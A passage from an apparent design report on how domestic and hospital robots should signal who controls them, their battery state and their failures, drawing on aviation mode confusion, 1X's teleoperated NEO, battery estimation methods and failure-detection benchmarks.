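*Mobile Teleoperation Interfaces for Domestic Service Robots* (Schwarz, Stückler and Behnke) describes a later version, in which the user could send the robot to the apartment door to accept a delivery and sign for it. The courier is a bystander dealing with a person he cannot see, and the interface gives information only to the person holding it.

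### Mode confusion

Mode confusion is a person's mistaken belief about which operating mode a machine is in. Aviation has the best-documented cases. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, was approaching San Francisco, and the pilot flying believed the autothrottle, which controls engine power, was maintaining the aircraft's speed. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2014 report, he had selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb. He then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it no longer controlled speed. The aircraft slowed to about 103 knots, against a target of 137, and hit a seawall short of the runway, killing three passengers.

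The crew missed the cockpit display's change to HOLD, even though they were trained and the display was accurate and current. The board also blamed poor monitoring of the airspeed, a late decision to abandon the landing, and the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described inadequately. People around a robot usually pay less attention to its mode indicator than pilots pay to a cockpit display.

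People may think software is controlling a home robot when an operator is, or the reverse. A resident who thinks software is in control may walk past the robot half-dressed while an operator is watching. A daughter who thinks an operator is watching over her father may go out, although the session ended ten minutes ago. Operators can also misjudge how much the robot does on its own. Someone used to a robot that avoids obstacles under manual control may drive a different model into a table.

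### Announcing and confirming a handover

Asiana's crew lost automatic speed control as a side effect of another action. A robot should therefore announce a change of control, preferably before it happens, rather than rely on people to notice a new word or colour. The announcement should name the new controller, because "remote mode" could mean that the owner, the manufacturer or an intruder is driving.

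The handover itself also needs a procedure. Pilots use a spoken exchange in which one says "You have the flight controls", the other replies "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats the opening words. A robot could do much the same:

1. The robot announces the change and the reason: "An operator will take over in 30 seconds to free the drawer."
2. It stops moving and shows "Waiting for operator". Nobody is in control of the task at this point, and the display should not suggest otherwise.
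3. The operator checks that the picture is live and confirms the takeover. Only then does the display change to "Operator in control".
4. At the end, the software confirms that it has control again, and the robot announces that the operator has disconnected.

If the operator never connects, the robot stays stopped and shows that it needs help. Without the second step, a display could switch to "Operator in control" as soon as the robot sent its request, and people might rely on an operator who was still helping another robot.

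People also need to know who can intervene. Anyone nearby should be able to stop a robot, including a visitor with no account. Only staff should restart it, because a passer-by may not know why it stopped. A label beside the stop button could read "Anyone may press this. Staff will restart the robot."

### Remote operators at home: 1X's NEO

In October 2025, the robotics company 1X launched NEO, a consumer humanoid robot for the home that can be controlled remotely, at $20,000 or $499 a month. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised in *NEO Home Robot* that NEO would open doors, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. For chores it did not know, owners could book a "1X Expert" to guide it.

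In what 1X calls Expert Mode, the owner chooses a chore and a time in the app, and a 1X employee wearing a virtual reality headset connects to the robot. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the employee can see and hear through the robot, that sessions happen only at the owner's request, and that the owner can end a task at any time. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026) adds that owners can blur people in the picture and put private rooms off limits.

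1X's product page, *NEO*, states that the robot "works autonomously by default" and that an Expert can "remotely supervise its actions at scheduled times". A default applies only when nobody chooses otherwise, so if NEO knows few chores, it could still spend most of its working hours under remote control. In Beer, Fisk and Rogers' framework, a supervisor watches a robot that does everything itself, but journalists who tried NEO saw something much closer to teleoperation.

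Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal published the best-known test of NEO in October 2025. The robot loaded forks into a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and fetched water from a fridge, but Fortune (2025) reports that it did none of these tasks autonomously. Компьютерра describes a second test, by the hosts of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, in which the robot failed to pick an object up off the floor and lost its balance, and a person again had to finish the tasks.

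These tests are a year old, and 1X has since reported progress. In a January 2026 press release (AAP, *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*), 1X announced a new AI model that let NEO attempt tasks not in its training data, such as ironing a shirt, and collect its own data without relying on operators. In July, 1X released a video of NEO's new hands changing a light bulb and picking grapes. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) cites Wired's reporting that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements in the video.

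It is still uncertain how much NEO will do on its own when it reaches customers. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that 1X had started full production in California and planned its first private deliveries by the end of 2026. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming". Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* quotes Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, as promising that the first customers' robots will handle "most of the things in your home autonomously", though with varying quality. Компьютерра reports him as saying that operators will do a significant part of the work at first. Both can be true if the robot handles many small tasks and operators handle the long ones, but a buyer who mainly wants a long task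 done, such as laundry, would then rely on operators at first.

### Cleaning services and visiting robots

Some households will encounter a humanoid robot without buying one. In *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Reuters, October 2026), Frandino reports on a San Francisco company that offers home cleaning by humanoid robots. In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, Crowe (2025) proposes a service that would rely on people much more openly, with remote workers operating robots stationed in homes, hotels and care facilities.

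A customer who books a robot to clean her home has less chance to learn about it than an owner does, because she may see it for one afternoon and never install its app. If the company sends a supervisor along, she can ask them who or what is controlling the robot. She can't see a remote supervisor, so the company should tell her when she books whether anyone will be watching, and the robot should tell her again at the door. The supervisor's role also matters, because someone who watches ten robots and steps in when one gets stuck sees much less of a home than someone who steers a single robot through every room.

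### Is remote help only temporary?

1X presents remote operation as a way to teach robots. When an operator uses NEO to fold a towel, the recording becomes a training example for the AI model. Homes vary far more than factories do, for example in where people keep cups or whether a cat is in the way, and companies argue that robots need experience of real homes to cope. "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," Børnich told the Wall Street Journal.

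Companies also have a financial reason to reduce remote operation. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* points out that a fully teleoperated robot needs a person for the entire task, while a more autonomous one needs only occasional orders. If a robot learns to do laundry with less help, the company pays for less of an operator's time.

But robots can learn without an operator in a customer's home. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker who can spend eight hours a day operating a robot to pour the same cup of coffee, in order to train it. Another manufacturer, Figure, trains on videos of people. Token Runner's *Who’s Holding the Controller?* (2026) reports Figure's September 2026 result that its robot's success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes rose from 9% to 56% when training began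 with these videos. Figure counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

That result weakens the claim that robots must learn from operators in customers' homes. It also suggests that people will be needed for some time, since even the better robot failed in 44% of attempts. Token Runner also cites the chief executive of another robot company, Zeroth, who considers remote operation in homes necessary for safety. That reason for using operators would still apply after robots had learned their tasks.

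Companies could help show whether remote help is temporary by publishing the share of robots' working time that operators spend in control each month. If the help is temporary, that share should fall. An owner's app could show the same figure for their robot: "Operator time this month: 3 h 40 min out of 9 h."

The learning argument also combines live viewing by an operator with the use of recordings for training, which owners may want to treat separately. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X as promising that owners can always opt out of helping to improve NEO. But an operator still has to see the kitchen to load the dishwasher, even if 1X never uses the recording for training. An app should therefore have separate entries for "An operator can see this now" and "1X will keep this for training".

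### Hidden observers and unlabelled videos

In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robot deception. A robot can mislead people about the outside world, pretend to have a state it lacks (such as pain), or conceal a capability or state it has. He calls the third kind hidden state deception and considers it the most serious because he sees it as a form of betrayal.

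In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero and colleagues (2024) used written scenarios to test how 498 participants judged three kinds of robot deception. In one scenario, a care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband will be home soon. In another, a shop robot complains of pain while moving furniture. In the third, a woman visits a house where a cleaning robot is filming her without her knowledge. Participants disapproved most of the filming robot and rated it the most deceptive. Most said nothing could justify the filming, although some suggested security. Participants tended to blame the robot's developers or owner.

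The study measured reactions to short stories about a hidden camera. A hidden operator might provoke a different reaction, and it could well be worse, since the visitor would be mistaken about who was in the room as well as about the camera. However, people who have lived with a useful robot for months may be more forgiving than people reading a story.

Promotional videos can also hide an operator. Viewers of a robot video need to know which of three things they are watching, according to *Is the Tech Really Ready For a Home Android* (2025): a robot acting autonomously, one following a pre-programmed sequence, or one under remote control. Token Runner checked ten videos by robot makers in October 2026 for an answer:

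| Does the video or the maker's page state that the robot is autonomous? | Videos | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 | Figure |
| For part of the video | 1 | AGIBOT |
| Not stated | 5 | Boston Dynamics (3), Unitree, UBTECH |
| Not checked | 1 | 1X |

None of the labels it found marked a moment when a person was steering the robot. Ten videos are too few to rank the companies, and a missing label does not prove that anyone was hiding an operator. Unitree, for example, labels some of its other posts "Fully Autonomous", although any such label records only what the maker claims.

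The reviewer Marques Brownlee noted that 1X had marked two scenes in its launch video, opening the door and putting away the dishes, as autonomous. Børnich replied that every action shown with an AI text overlay was "100% autonomous". Labels on individual scenes are more useful than one label for a whole video, but viewers have to infer whether the robot was autonomous in the unmarked scenes. A maker could remove the doubt by labelling the remote-controlled scenes too.

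### Is a light enough?

BGR reports that the glowing rings at NEO's ears turn blue when an operator has permission to take over, and Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes* attributes a similar statement to 1X. The light is a useful reminder for an owner who booked the session and knows the colour, but a friend who drops in halfway through has to notice it, know what it means, realise that the operator can see and hear her, and know how to object.

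A visitor may well not notice NEO's light rings. *Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff et al., 2015) tested whether people notice the light that shows a laptop's camera is on. Only 45% of participants noticed it while working on the computer, and 5% noticed it while doing a paper task in front of the laptop. A more prominent on-screen indicator raised those figures to 93% and 59%. NEO's rings are larger than a laptop light and sit on a moving robot, which should help, but a visitor may also be behind the robot or busy talking.

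The rings are even harder to interpret because the product page describes them as showing "state and status (battery, attention, etc.)", so a visitor who sees them glow could reasonably think that NEO is charging or listening. NEO's owner can also drive it from anywhere with a phone and a headset. If the rings turned the same blue for the owner as for a 1X operator, a babysitter would not know whether her employer or a stranger at 1X was watching.

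People can misunderstand what a robot does even when it carries an explicit notice. In 2022, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that intimate pictures taken by test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum had ended up on social media after being sent to contract workers for labelling. iRobot, the manufacturer, said that these robots had a bright green sticker stating that they were recording video, and that the testers had agreed to it. Some testers later told Guo that they had not expected people to look at the pictures.

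A light also has to be reliable. *iSeeYou* (Brocker and Checkoway, 2014) showed that an attacker could reprogram the camera in older MacBooks to record with its light off. A robot maker can reduce that risk by wiring the light to the camera's power supply. But a home robot needs its camera to walk around, so this light would be on most of the time and could not show whether a person was watching. To show that, the robot needs an indicator tied to the outgoing video, ideally through a separate chip that blocks the stream if the indicator fails.

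A spoken message would give the visitor more information than a light. In the Wall Street Journal's test, a voice said, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building." A robot could play a similar message when a session starts and whenever it enters an occupied room: "A 1X operator is loading the dishwasher and can see and hear you. Say 'pause' to stop the video." Crowe wants 1X to be open about remote control and to protect its operators' anonymity. This message would do both because it gives the operator's role and employer but no name. The light can then serve as a reminder for people who have already heard what it means.

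## Battery state: how much work is left

The "30%" on a delivery robot's screen is an estimate, though a nurse may take it for a measurement. No sensor measures a battery's state of charge directly, so software estimates it from measurements of current, voltage and temperature. Even if the estimate were perfect, the nurse could not tell from it whether the robot can take medication to Ward 4 and get back to its charger.

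### Estimating the state of charge

The simplest method, Coulomb counting, keeps track of the charge that flows out of the battery. *Simultaneous improvement of control and estimation for battery management systems* (2025) gives the formula. Without its term for losses, it is:

SOC(t) = SOC(0) − (1/Q) ∫₀ᵗ I(τ) dτ

Here SOC(0) is the starting state of charge, I is the current leaving the battery and Q is the battery's capacity. A full 20 Ah battery that supplies 5 A for two hours loses 10 Ah and ends at 50%. During charging the current is negative, so the state of charge rises.

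Coulomb counting works well over short periods, but *Koopman Spectral Analysis of Lithium-Ion Battery Dynamics* (2026) notes that its errors accumulate and that it depends on the starting value. If the software starts at 90% when the true charge is 80%, its later readings will also be about 10 points too high.

In *A Critical Look at Coulomb Counting*, Movassagh, Raihan and colleagues (2021) worked out how the other errors grow. Random noise in the current sensor largely averages out, and in their simulation it shifted the estimate only slightly after 3.5 hours. A constant offset accumulates, so if the sensor on a 20 Ah battery reads 0.05 A too low, the estimate will be 6 percentage points too high after a day.

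A wrong figure for the battery's capacity can cause a larger error. Movassagh and colleagues calculate that if the capacity is uncertain by 10% (one standard deviation), a reading of 40% means a true charge of 32% to 48%, with 95% confidence. Their example starts with an empty battery and counts the charge added. A robot that leaves its charger full counts the charge used, and the error grows with that amount, so at a reading of 40% the same formula gives 28% to 52%. The reading therefore gets less reliable as the battery runs down, when people most need it.

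Voltage provides a second estimate, which does not drift. A battery's resting voltage falls as it empties, so software can look up the matching state of charge in a table. But the voltage also drops whenever the battery supplies current. A battery with an internal resistance of 0.1 ohms reads 1 V low while it supplies 10 A, so a robot climbing a ramp could appear to lose charge and then regain it at the top. Lithium iron phosphate batteries are also harder to measure this way because their voltage barely changes over the middle of the range, so a tiny error in voltage becomes a large error in charge.

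Engineers often combine the two methods in a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the new state of charge by Coulomb counting, then uses a battery model to predict the voltage. If the measured voltage is lower than predicted, the filter lowers its estimate of the charge. The size of the correction depends on how much error the designers expect from each method. Movassagh and colleagues warn that if the designers set the expected counting error too low, the voltage will have no effect on the estimate, and if they set it too high, the estimates will be erratic.

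The accuracy of a charge estimate also depends on the battery model. *Residual Bias Compensation Dual Extended Kalman Filter for Physics-Based SOC Estimation* (2025) tested a conventional filter on a lithium iron phosphate cell and found a typical error of 3.75 percentage points. A second filter that continuously corrected the model cut the error to 0.20 points. The experiment used a single cell, and the error may well be larger for a worn battery in a hospital robot.

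Software can also reset the count when the battery is full or has rested for a while. A busy robot that charges for a few minutes between jobs gives the software few chances to do this.

### Worn batteries

A battery holds less energy as it ages. A new battery with a usable capacity of 500 watt-hours (Wh) holds 400 Wh at 80%. (One watt-hour runs a one-watt device for an hour.) Once its capacity has fallen to 350 Wh, it holds only 280 Wh at 80%, but the screen still shows 80%.

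A robot that always waits on its charger at 100% may wear out its battery sooner. *Robust Optimal Task Planning to Maximize Battery Life* (2025) points out that batteries lose capacity when they sit idle at a high charge, and recommends keeping idle robots at a low charge. A hospital might reasonably hold its idle robots at 60%, though this leaves less energy for an urgent job. The screen should then read "Ready, holding at 60%" so that staff don't think the charger is broken.

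### Can it finish this task?

To answer that question, software has to compare the energy left with the energy the robot will need. *HMR-ODTA* (2025), which deals with assigning jobs to mobile robots, counts the energy to reach the pickup point, carry the load and return to the nearest charger. For a hospital robot that already has the medication on board, the sum might look like this:

| Item | Energy |
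|---|---|
| Left in the battery (30% of 500 Wh) | 150 Wh |
| Delivery to Ward 4 | −60 Wh |
| Return to the charger | −15 Wh |
| Reserve | −50 Wh |
| Margin | 25 Wh |

The robot can go, but the 25 Wh margin is only 5% of the battery's capacity. If the true state of charge is 25%, there is no margin and any delay will use some of the reserve. Battery wear can also remove the margin. If the battery now holds 400 Wh and the software is still set to 500 Wh, then 30% is really 120 Wh, which is 5 Wh less than the robot needs.

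The size of the reserve should depend on the trip. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a solar-assisted rover, treats the reserve as a "route-dependent planning allocation, not a universal percentage". A robot that draws 60 W while it waits 20 minutes for a lift uses 20 Wh without getting closer to the ward, so a route with two lifts needs a larger reserve than one along a single corridor.

The 60 Wh for the delivery is a forecast, which robots can make fairly well. *Data-Driven Autoregressive Power Prediction for GTernal Robots in the Robotarium* (2026) found that a small robot's previous power reading explained 90% of the variation in its consumption, while its speed explained 16%. The previous reading is more useful for predicting power use over the next few moments than on a ramp at the far end of the building. *Power-Efficient Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reports more than 95% accuracy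 in predicting a whole robot's power use. A 5% error on the 75 Wh round trip is less than 4 Wh, so the battery estimate and unexpected waits are bigger concerns here.

The software should also repeat the calculation during the trip. *Autonomous Exploration with Terrestrial-Aerial Bimodal Vehicles* (2025) describes a robot that drives and flies, and that heads home once its remaining energy falls to or below a cautious estimate of the energy it needs to return.

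### Percentage, time left or a direct answer

A delivery robot could show its battery state as "30%", "1 h 15 min left" or "Can finish this delivery and return". A percentage is familiar and helps a technician compare robots, but a nurse would need to know the battery's capacity and the route to work out how many deliveries the robot can still make.

Time left is easier to plan around, but it depends on what the robot does next. A robot with 150 Wh left can drive for 1 hour 15 minutes at 120 W or stand still for 3 hours 45 minutes at 40 W. According to Maxtronics' *ALBattery*, a manual page for the small humanoid robot NAO, a sitting NAO may have a few minutes left after a low-battery notice, but a walking one could run out within 30 seconds.

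For the nurse, the direct answer is the best of the three, provided it names the task, because "Battery OK" may be true for this delivery but not the next. The answer also relies on a good deal of estimation that isn't shown, so the technician should be able to open the figures behind it.

Designers could show the uncertainty as a probability. *Adaptive Probabilistic Planning for the Uncertain and Dynamic Orienteering Problem* (2024) does something similar inside a drone's planning software, which works to a set level of confidence that the drone will complete its mission. Suppose the combined error in the hospital robot's sum follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 Wh. The robot then has about an 84% chance of returning with its reserve untouched and about a 99.9% chance of returning at all, because the margin and reserve total 75 Wh. A sentence such as "Can finish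 and return, but a long delay may force it to charge first" works better than either number alone, since 84% would worry people needlessly and 99.9% would hide how little energy the robot has to spare.

There is little evidence on how people read robots' battery displays. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* suggests that simple lights suit battery levels, but did not include battery level among the five messages it tested with 100 people online and 139 in a museum. Studies of other devices offer some hints. Electric-car drivers who saw a deliberately vague range kept their trust in the car and adapted their driving better than drivers who saw an exact one. Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied phones with a battery-saving mode that showed its effect during use. When performance dropped sharply, the display could frustrate users, who quickly turned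 the mode off. Nurses may react the same way to a robot that displays its energy savings while delivering medication late.

### Low-battery thresholds

Many robots respond when the battery falls to a fixed level. The diagnostics page for PAL Robotics' service robots turns red below 20%. On one series of Bosch robot vacuums, a flashing light means the robot will interrupt a full clean, return to its charger and resume once fully charged. If the battery runs low a second time, the robot ends the clean. It doesn't interrupt a short spot clean, and switches itself off if the charge gets too low.

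A fixed percentage is simple, but it ignores the job. At 22% the hospital robot has 110 Wh, so a 20% warning would stay off, although the Ward 4 delivery requires 125 Wh including the reserve. At 15% the same robot could safely do an errand next door to its charger. It makes more sense to work the thresholds out from the energy budget:

| Threshold | Energy left in the example | Message |
|---|---|---|
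| Warn | 150 Wh: one more delivery, with little margin | "Can do one more delivery, then needs to charge." |
| Refuse new tasks | Under 125 Wh | "Charging first. Ready for Ward 4 at about 15:10." |
| Abandon the task and dock | 65 Wh before reaching the ward: the return trip plus the reserve | "Going back to charge. Collect the medication at the charging station or call 4417." |
| Shut down safely | Too little to reach the charger | "Battery empty. Medication on board. Call 4417." |

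The third threshold needs some judgement. A robot ten metres from the ward should use a little of its reserve to deliver the medication, since turning back would leave the nurse without it and save almost no energy. At the last threshold, the robot should use its remaining energy to pull over, send its location and shut down properly.

Abandoning a task is much worse when the task involves a person. If a robot guiding a visitor with poor eyesight leaves for its charger halfway, she is stranded in an unfamiliar corridor. The energy budget for such a task should include getting her to a staffed desk. If the battery cannot cover the whole route, the robot should tell her before they set off: "I can take you as far as reception, where someone will meet you." If it still runs low on the way, it should call staff and use its reserve to stay with her or reach the nearest desk.

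### Robots that may fall when the power fails

A wheeled delivery robot with a flat battery usually stops where it is, which is a nuisance in a corridor and dangerous in a doorway that people need in an emergency. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026) reports that a train destroyed a food delivery robot stuck on railway tracks, though nobody was hurt. The recorded cause was a hardware failure, not the battery, but a robot that ran out of energy there would be in the same danger.

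According to Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, cutting the power makes an industrial arm safe but can make a humanoid fall, possibly causing more harm than the hazard that prompted the stop. MIT Technology Review reports that physical stability is the main safety concern of the IEEE's Humanoid Study Group. The group's report calls for new tests of stability and of how robots fall, according to Prather in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*.

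ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for legged and wheeled robots that must actively balance and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In its proposal, ISO noted that its existing rules for industrial robots and driverless trucks did not deal with these machines. The new standard is still a committee draft and applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it will not cover humanoids in homes.

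A balancing robot's last battery threshold must leave it enough time to sit or kneel under control, away from people and stairs. The NAO's 30 seconds might be enough to sit down, but hardly enough to walk to a charger in another room. The message should also change from "Battery low" to "Sitting down now. Please keep clear."

### Charging and battery swaps

A robot that charges itself can work for weeks. *The STRANDS Project* (2016) reports a 28-day run by an indoor robot, and notes that robots without automatic charging manage only hours. But docking can fail. During a 16-day test of Sobi, the guide robot in Hannover, Stuede and colleagues counted 27 successful dockings in 28 attempts. The one failure ended in an emergency shutdown, and somebody had to switch the robot back on by hand. Twice, software errors also stopped Sobi from being sent to its charger, and people had to step in before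 it shut down.

Docking gets harder when a robot loses track of its position. The robot in *Learning to Navigate from Scratch using World Models and Curiosity* (2023) docked successfully in 96% of attempts in a small space but only 74% in a large one, mainly because its wheels drifted. A robot's energy budget should therefore include enough charge for a second docking attempt, and a robot that still cannot dock should call for help before its battery runs out.

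While a robot charges, staff mostly want to know when they can use it. A robot that has 50 Wh, needs 125 Wh for its next delivery and gains 150 Wh an hour will be ready in half an hour, though a full charge would take three hours. The display should use the current flowing into the battery to tell whether the robot is charging, because a robot with dirty contacts can sit on its charger without gaining any charge.

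Swapping the battery is quicker than recharging it, but someone has to do it. *Eliciting New Perspectives in RtD Studies through Annotated Portfolios* (2024) describes how designers imagined two robots driving to a base station to recharge, but had to change the batteries by hand once the robots were deployed. A swap also upsets the battery estimate. If the software treats the new battery as full and as good as the old one, it will count down from the wrong starting point with the wrong capacity. A battery that stores its own identity, charge and wear avoids this. Without one, the robot should show "Battery changed, checking charge" until the software has a resting voltage reading.

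## Errors: detecting them and saying what to do

Software can usually forecast when a battery will run down, but most other failures come with less warning. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) reports that robots in the field often run for only a few hours between failures, and that even trained roboticists often cannot identify the cause of a failure from its symptoms.

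People tend to mix up the terms fault, error and failure. A fault is whatever puts the robot into a bad state, an error is the bad state itself, and a failure is the resulting lapse in what the robot does. In an example from *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot*, too much light in a camera image (the fault) makes the software miss a white glue bottle (the error), so the robot leaves the bottle out when it tells its user what it has found (the failure). An "error message" on a robot's screen may refer to any of the three.

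### Technical and interaction failures

Honig and Oron-Gilad divide failures into technical failures and interaction failures. Technical failures, such as a jammed wheel or a crashed navigation program, come from the robot's hardware or software. Interaction failures arise when the robot interacts with people, other machines or its surroundings. They include human mistakes, such as a nurse putting medication in the wrong drawer, and breaches of social norms, such as a robot driving between a doctor and the family she is talking to.

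The division helps determine who should get the message. A jammed wheel needs a technician, but the nurse can move the medication herself once she knows about it. The division also affects whether there is a message at all. Sensors can measure a motor's current and temperature, but none measures rudeness, and the robot may interrupt the family while every component is working normally. Giuliani, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions*, note that robots often fail to detect errors that people make. Research has the same gap, since almost all the failures in the 52 studies that Honig and Oron-Gilad reviewed were technical, and none of the studies focused on human error.

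### What the robot has and has not detected

For someone reading a display, it matters at least as much how far the robot has diagnosed its own failure:

| What the software has detected | Example | What the robot can report |
|---|---|---|
| The failure and its cause | The left motor has overheated | "The left motor is too hot. The robot must cool down for 20 minutes." |
| The failure but not its cause | The wheels are turning but the robot is not moving | "The robot is stuck. Cause unknown." |
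| Nothing | The robot has handed over the wrong packet | "Delivered" |

When the software can't identify the cause of an error, showing "Cause unknown" can be better than guessing, even though it looks unhelpful. A wrong guess can send a technician to the wrong part, and the person on the spot may be able to see at once that a wheel is caught on a cable.

The third case is the most dangerous because the robot reports success. Nobody will look for a problem until a patient gets the wrong drug or somebody happens to check the packet.

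### How robots detect failures

The simplest detectors check hardware readings against limits. If a motor draws too much current or gets too hot, its controller stops it and reports a fault. These detectors are cheap and usually identify the right component, but not always the reason for the fault. A motor may draw a high current because its wheel is jammed or because the robot is climbing a steep ramp with a full load.

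A timeout detects that a step has taken too long. If a lift ride normally takes one minute, the software might raise an alert after four. A shorter limit would cause false alarms at busy times, and a longer one would leave the medication in the lift for longer before anyone was alerted. Timeouts also miss errors that don't delay the step, such as picking up the wrong item.

Other checks test whether the conditions for an action hold and whether the action had the expected effect. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that picks up screws for gearbox kits and whose program contains "assumption checkers". While the robot looks for a screw, one checker tests whether the camera image is up to date, and others test the result of each action. If a check fails, the robot tries again, up to three times. Checks made before an action can catch a problem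 before it becomes a failure. However, programmers have to anticipate each assumption, and a robot that checks whether its gripper is holding something may still be holding the wrong thing.

Many newer robots run on a learned model, called a policy, and have no list of steps to check. Some detectors monitor the policy and raise an alert when its internal signals or planned movements differ from those in successful runs. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) reports that most of these detectors need no examples of failure and can stop a robot mid-action. But each works with only one policy, and those that read its internal signals become less accurate with clutter, different lighting or unfamiliar objects.

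People nearby may notice a failure that the robot has missed. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) describes a robot that detects its errors from the reactions of people working with it on an assembly task. Participants preferred its error handling to that of a robot without this ability. The method needs somebody to be watching, and a hospital would have to decide whether to let its robots monitor people's faces.

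### Can an AI model see that a robot has failed?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input. A developer can give it a recording of a robot's attempt and the original instruction, then ask whether the robot succeeded. One model could in principle check any task on any robot, without a programmer writing each check.

Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 such models on 2,197 attempts by robot arms, taken from 14 public collections. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures a model detects and the share of successes it correctly identifies. Guessing gives 0.50. Counting only detected failures can be misleading, because one model detected every failure in a collection that contained only failures by labeling almost everything a failure.

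The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Models did well when they could judge the result from which object had moved, but badly when it depended on whether two parts were touching, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. No model scored above 0.60 on a set of precise assembly tasks. When the evidence was ambiguous, the model whose reasoning the researchers studied tended to assume that the robot had succeeded, a bias that produces silent failures.

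In FailBench, all five detectors trained specifically to spot robot failures scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. One of them, described in *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), was trained on some 36,000 examples generated by altering successful attempts. Adding it to a robot's control system raised the robot's success rate, both in simulation and in the real world. In FailBench, it scored 0.85 on a collection that its own developers had built, better than any other model, but only 0.63 on average. A hospital should therefore ask a supplier how its detector performed on robots and tasks that the supplier had not used to develop it.

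Part of the problem is that the important detail occupies little of the picture. When Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash choose the relevant area and then judge only that area, its score rose from 0.773 to 0.797. This corrected 223 judgements but made 160 others wrong. Newer models may do better, and the benchmark covers only arms with simple grippers working at a table. It also excludes force and sound, which some of the collections had recorded. For a delivery robot, a weight sensor in the drawer may be a better check that someone has taken the medication than a model judging a picture of it.

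### Why most alerts can be false

Even a much better detector can produce mostly false alerts, because most of what a robot does goes well. Suppose a robot carries out 1,000 steps and 2% of them fail. Its detector catches 90% of the failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of the good steps:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed steps | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Good steps | 49 | 931 | 980 |
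| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alerts (about 27%) are real, so a nurse who receives all of them may well start to ignore them.

A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 would do far worse. If it caught 77% of failures and wrongly flagged 23% of good steps, it would raise about 15 true alerts and 225 false ones, so only about 6% of its alerts would be real. A detector biased towards reporting success would raise fewer false alarms but miss more failures.

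Designers can change the balance between false alerts and missed failures by moving the alert threshold. If a stricter threshold catches only 70% of failures but flags just 1% of good steps, the detector gives 14 true alerts and about 10 false ones, and misses 6 failures. More than half of the alerts are now real, but the detector misses four more failures than before. That may be acceptable for a robot carrying linen but not for one carrying medication, so a single threshold will not suit every task.

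It is often better for the robot to check again before it alerts anyone. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the two would agree on about 16 real failures and only 2 or 3 false ones. In practice, their mistakes are rarely independent. When Navasardyan and colleagues combined their three best models by majority vote, the computation tripled but the score rose only from 0.76 to 0.78. A camera and a weight sensor are less likely to be wrong for the same reason than two models using the same image.

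The message "No errors" can be wrong, because 2 of the 933 steps without an alert in this example failed. If a delivery takes 20 steps, the 1,000 steps make up 50 deliveries, and those two silent failures could spoil 4% of them. "No problems detected" is more accurate, and stating what the robot checked is better still: "Drawer emptied at 14:10. Contents not checked." A nurse can then see that she still needs to check the packet.

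### What to put in an error message

Suppose the hospital robot stops because a wheel has jammed. Its screen could show "E-214 LEFT DRIVE OVERCURRENT", which is useful to a technician with the manual. The nurse needs a message with four parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened | "A wheel has jammed and the robot cannot move." |
| What it affects | "The 14:00 medication for Ward 4 is still on board." |
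| What the robot will do | "It will stay here. It has alerted the technicians." |
| What the person should do | "Open the drawer with your badge and take the medication to Ward 4. Do not push the robot." |

The third part must not promise more than the robot can confirm. For example, "A technician is on the way" is true only once a technician has accepted the job. If nobody has accepted it, the nurse may need to phone.

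The fault code can still appear in small print at the bottom, so she can read it out over the phone. Jibo, a home assistant robot that Honig and Oron-Gilad mention, showed both a code and a message. A patient in the corridor needs only a short message, such as "Broken down. Please walk round."

The robot can give most of this information even if it does not know the cause. The first part becomes "The robot has stopped and the cause is unknown", and the other three stay nearly the same, although the nurse might also look for something caught in the wheels.

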